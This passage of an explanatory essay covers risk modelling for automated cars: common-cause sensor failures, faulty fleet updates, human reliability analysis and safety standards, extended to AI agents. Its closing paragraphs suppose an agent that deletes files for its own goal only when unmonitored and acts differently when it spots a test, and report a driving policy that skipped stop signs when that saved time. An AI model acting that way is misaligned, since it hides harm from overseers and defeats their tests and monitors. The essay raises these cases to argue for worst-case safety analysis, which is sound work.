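In their example the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. With the cautious estimates 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, the vote fails about 11 times in a million. Testing the whole system as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure. (A later example in the document prints the three sensor probabilities ten times too low, which would make the vote look 100 times better than it is.)

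If the three channels failed independently, each could fail about once in 2,450 encounters with the partly blocked lane, and the vote would still meet the limit of one failure in 2 million. But if 5 percent of each channel's failures were common to all three, the vote would fail about 40 times as often as the limit allows.

Werling and colleagues name several common causes, meaning conditions that affect several parts of the system at once. Radar and laser scanners can have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. They train the channels on separate data, look for common causes, and include them explicitly in the simulation. This is better than assuming that errors are independent, but it covers only the common causes that someone has thought of.

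### One update, every car

Software updates are a source of common-cause failure across a fleet. A faulty release makes every car that installs it dangerous in the same week, whereas a worn sensor affects only one car. The regression behind Waymo's school-bus recall spread through a software update.

A risk model can include the chance of a faulty software update as a separate branch. Suppose a fleet of a million cars makes 16.4 million approaches to red lights a day, and each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault that makes the cars run one red light in 10,000. If the company needs 30 days to find and fix the fault, a faulty update would cause about 49,000 violations. Averaged over good and bad updates, that is about 490 violations per update, or 5,900 a year with monthly updates. The fleet's ordinary failures, at one per million approaches, would add about 6,000 a year.

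Ordinary failures make up half of this total and occur at a fairly steady rate. Faulty updates make up the other half, but about 89 percent of years would pass without one. A company could therefore go several years with a record that reflected only half of its average risk.

Releasing an update to a few cars first is an easy remedy. If 1 percent of the fleet installed the faulty version, those cars would run about 16 red lights a day. A company that noticed within three days would have about 50 violations instead of 49,000. This works only if the company detects violations that don't end in a crash, since at a crash rate of 2 percent per violation, 50 violations would cause one crash on average. A fault that appears only in winter sun or in one city could also go undetected in the trial.

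### How engineers model human error

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous sites have long assigned probabilities to human mistakes, including those a trained operator might make on a simple task. This practice is called *human reliability analysis*. In the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Jeremy Williams introduced in 1986, even a completely familiar, highly practised task has a nominal error probability of 0.0004, or one in 2,500. That figure is for a motivated expert who has time to correct mistakes.

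The analyst then adjusts the error probability for the circumstances. A shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11. If the analyst judges that half of this effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and the error probability rises to 0.0024. A model of automated driving could use multipliers for low sun, worn lane markings or temporary signals in the same way. An advantage is that engineers can measure these multipliers by replaying recorded scenes.

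Human reliability analysis also has a rule for checks that aren't independent. In Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator, "low dependence" between two tasks means that after an error in the first, the probability of an error in the second is (1 + 19*q*)/20, where *q* is its usual error probability. This is at least 5 percent, however reliable the second person is. If each task has a usual error probability of one in 10,000, both fail about five times in a million, the same result as for two channels that share 5 percent of their failures.

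A situation that confused an automated car's software may also confuse the remote assistant who has to judge it, and for the same reason, as may have happened with the school bus in Austin. Multiplying the software's failure probability by the assistant's average error rate would then underestimate the probability that both fail.

The numbers in human reliability analysis are rough, and many come from expert judgement. The comparison with cars is also flawed in an important way, because cars with the same software share their weaknesses, whereas drivers' errors are spread out by their different habits and bad days. An error probability borrowed from human tasks would not account for these shared weaknesses.

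### What the safety standards accept

Safety standards differ in whether they allow a known failure to remain. ISO 26262 calls for a numerical estimate of random hardware failures at its stricter levels. For software, it relies mainly on evidence of a good development process. In Werling and colleagues' example, the program that counts the sensors' votes has to pass an automatic analysis of its code, and the tests have to run every line and branch. Engineers are expected to fix any error they find. Werling and colleagues argue that this can't work for perception, which has "infrequent but non-negligible failures" however much engineers improve it.

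ISO 21448 accepts a remaining failure rate if it meets a numerical limit that the developer has justified. Burton writes this condition as a probability. The system must safely handle at least a required share of the inputs it is meant to work for, weighted by how often they occur. Engineers can't calculate that share for every possible input, so they use the failure rate measured in tests instead. Burton considers test results alone insufficient and adds evidence about weaknesses in the trained model and about how well other parts of the system catch its errors.

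Neither standard explains in detail how to derive an acceptable failure rate for a component from an acceptable number of injuries. Werling and colleagues find the same omission in ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which treats the component's target as already set. One way to derive the rate is to work backwards through an event tree.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety equipment, has numerical bands for failure rates, but an analyst who picks the wrong one can be misled. The standard counts failures per demand for equipment that has to act no more than once a year, and failures per hour for anything more frequent. A car that meets 15 red lights an hour and fails at one in a million fails 1.5 times per 100,000 hours, which is too often even for the lowest level. If the analyst used the per-demand bands instead, the same car would seem to fail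 a tenth as often as the lower end of the strictest band, which runs from one failure in 100,000 demands to one in 10,000.

The acceptable failure rate depends on whether a human driver can correct the failure. Werling and colleagues suggest that one failure per 1,000 hours could be tolerable for a Level 2 lane-keeping system with limited steering force, because a driver can easily correct it. They add that this reasoning doesn't apply to Level 3 and above.

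### Carrying the term over to other AI systems

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that these failures hold lessons for other uses of AI. A language model predicts words and a driving system predicts its surroundings, but both rely on statistical patterns in their training data, and neither understands the situation as a person would. Both can therefore fail in ways their developers don't foresee. If she is right, a risk model for an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) should also include a small probability of simple mistakes.

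The tree has the same form. Suppose that agents at a company issue 100 million commands a year and one in a million deletes a file that it shouldn't. If backups or human reviewers rescue 95 percent of those files, the company permanently loses five files a year. As with cars, setting the error rate to zero would make the model show no benefit from the backups.

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) found that a constant failure rate describes agents' results on one set of tasks fairly well. Under that model, an agent that succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks would succeed at 99 percent of tasks only if they took about nine minutes or less. The same exponential formula gives the chance of driving a given distance without a failure. The model is only an approximation, because an agent that notices its mistakes can recover from them, and some tasks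 have one hard step that decides the outcome.

Some failures are too rare to appear in testing but still occur in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one request in 100 million. A test with a million requests would probably miss this failure, but it would occur about 100 times in 10 billion user requests. They build on a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025, which doesn't require any observed failures. It scores each test input by how close the model came to failing, fits a straight line to the highest scores on a suitable scale, and extends the line to rarer inputs.

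Engineers could try this with red lights by recording the highest probability that the software gave to "green" while the light was red. But the forecast is reliable only if the rarest cases continue the line. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user requests marked as toxic, it underestimated the worst risk for all 11 language models they tested, in one case by a factor of about 60. Such an error can occur when the test set lacks a kind of input, which for a car could be an unusual traffic signal.

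Training the models to make the forecast more accurate cut its squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in the two main experiments. One was a game in which a model had to keep a password secret, and the other was a simple simulated maze with rare traps, so it is too early to rely on the method for anything dangerous.

Whether an AI system's errors are random also matters. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated errors that a model repeats on every attempt from errors that vary between attempts. The varying errors made up a larger share of the total when models reasoned or acted for longer. This gives some support to treating failures on long tasks as accidents that happen with some probability. It doesn't show that repeated errors are harmless, and varying errors can still share a cause across many copies of a model.

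The event tree fails more seriously if errors help an agent achieve a goal. Suppose an automatic monitor misses 5 percent of the wrongful deletions in the earlier example. If the agents delete files by accident, the monitor catches 95 of the 100. But if an agent deletes files to further a goal and can tell when it isn't being monitored, it may act only then, and the monitor would catch none. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but 20 times as many deletions go undetected in the second. Clean test results would also be weak evidence of safety, because the agent might behave differently whenever it recognised a test.

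A mild version of this already exists in simulated driving. The policy that stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching broke the rule when doing so saved time and carried little risk of a collision, not at random. A tree that treated violations and cross traffic as independent would predict too many crashes for that policy, and a test with constant cross traffic would find no violations.

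For errors of this kind, an analyst should make the safer assumption that the system acts when the safeguards are weakest, and estimate how much harm it could do before somebody stopped it, instead of multiplying average probabilities. Testers have to search for situations in which the system would benefit from breaking the rule, since a random sample of ordinary use may contain very few.
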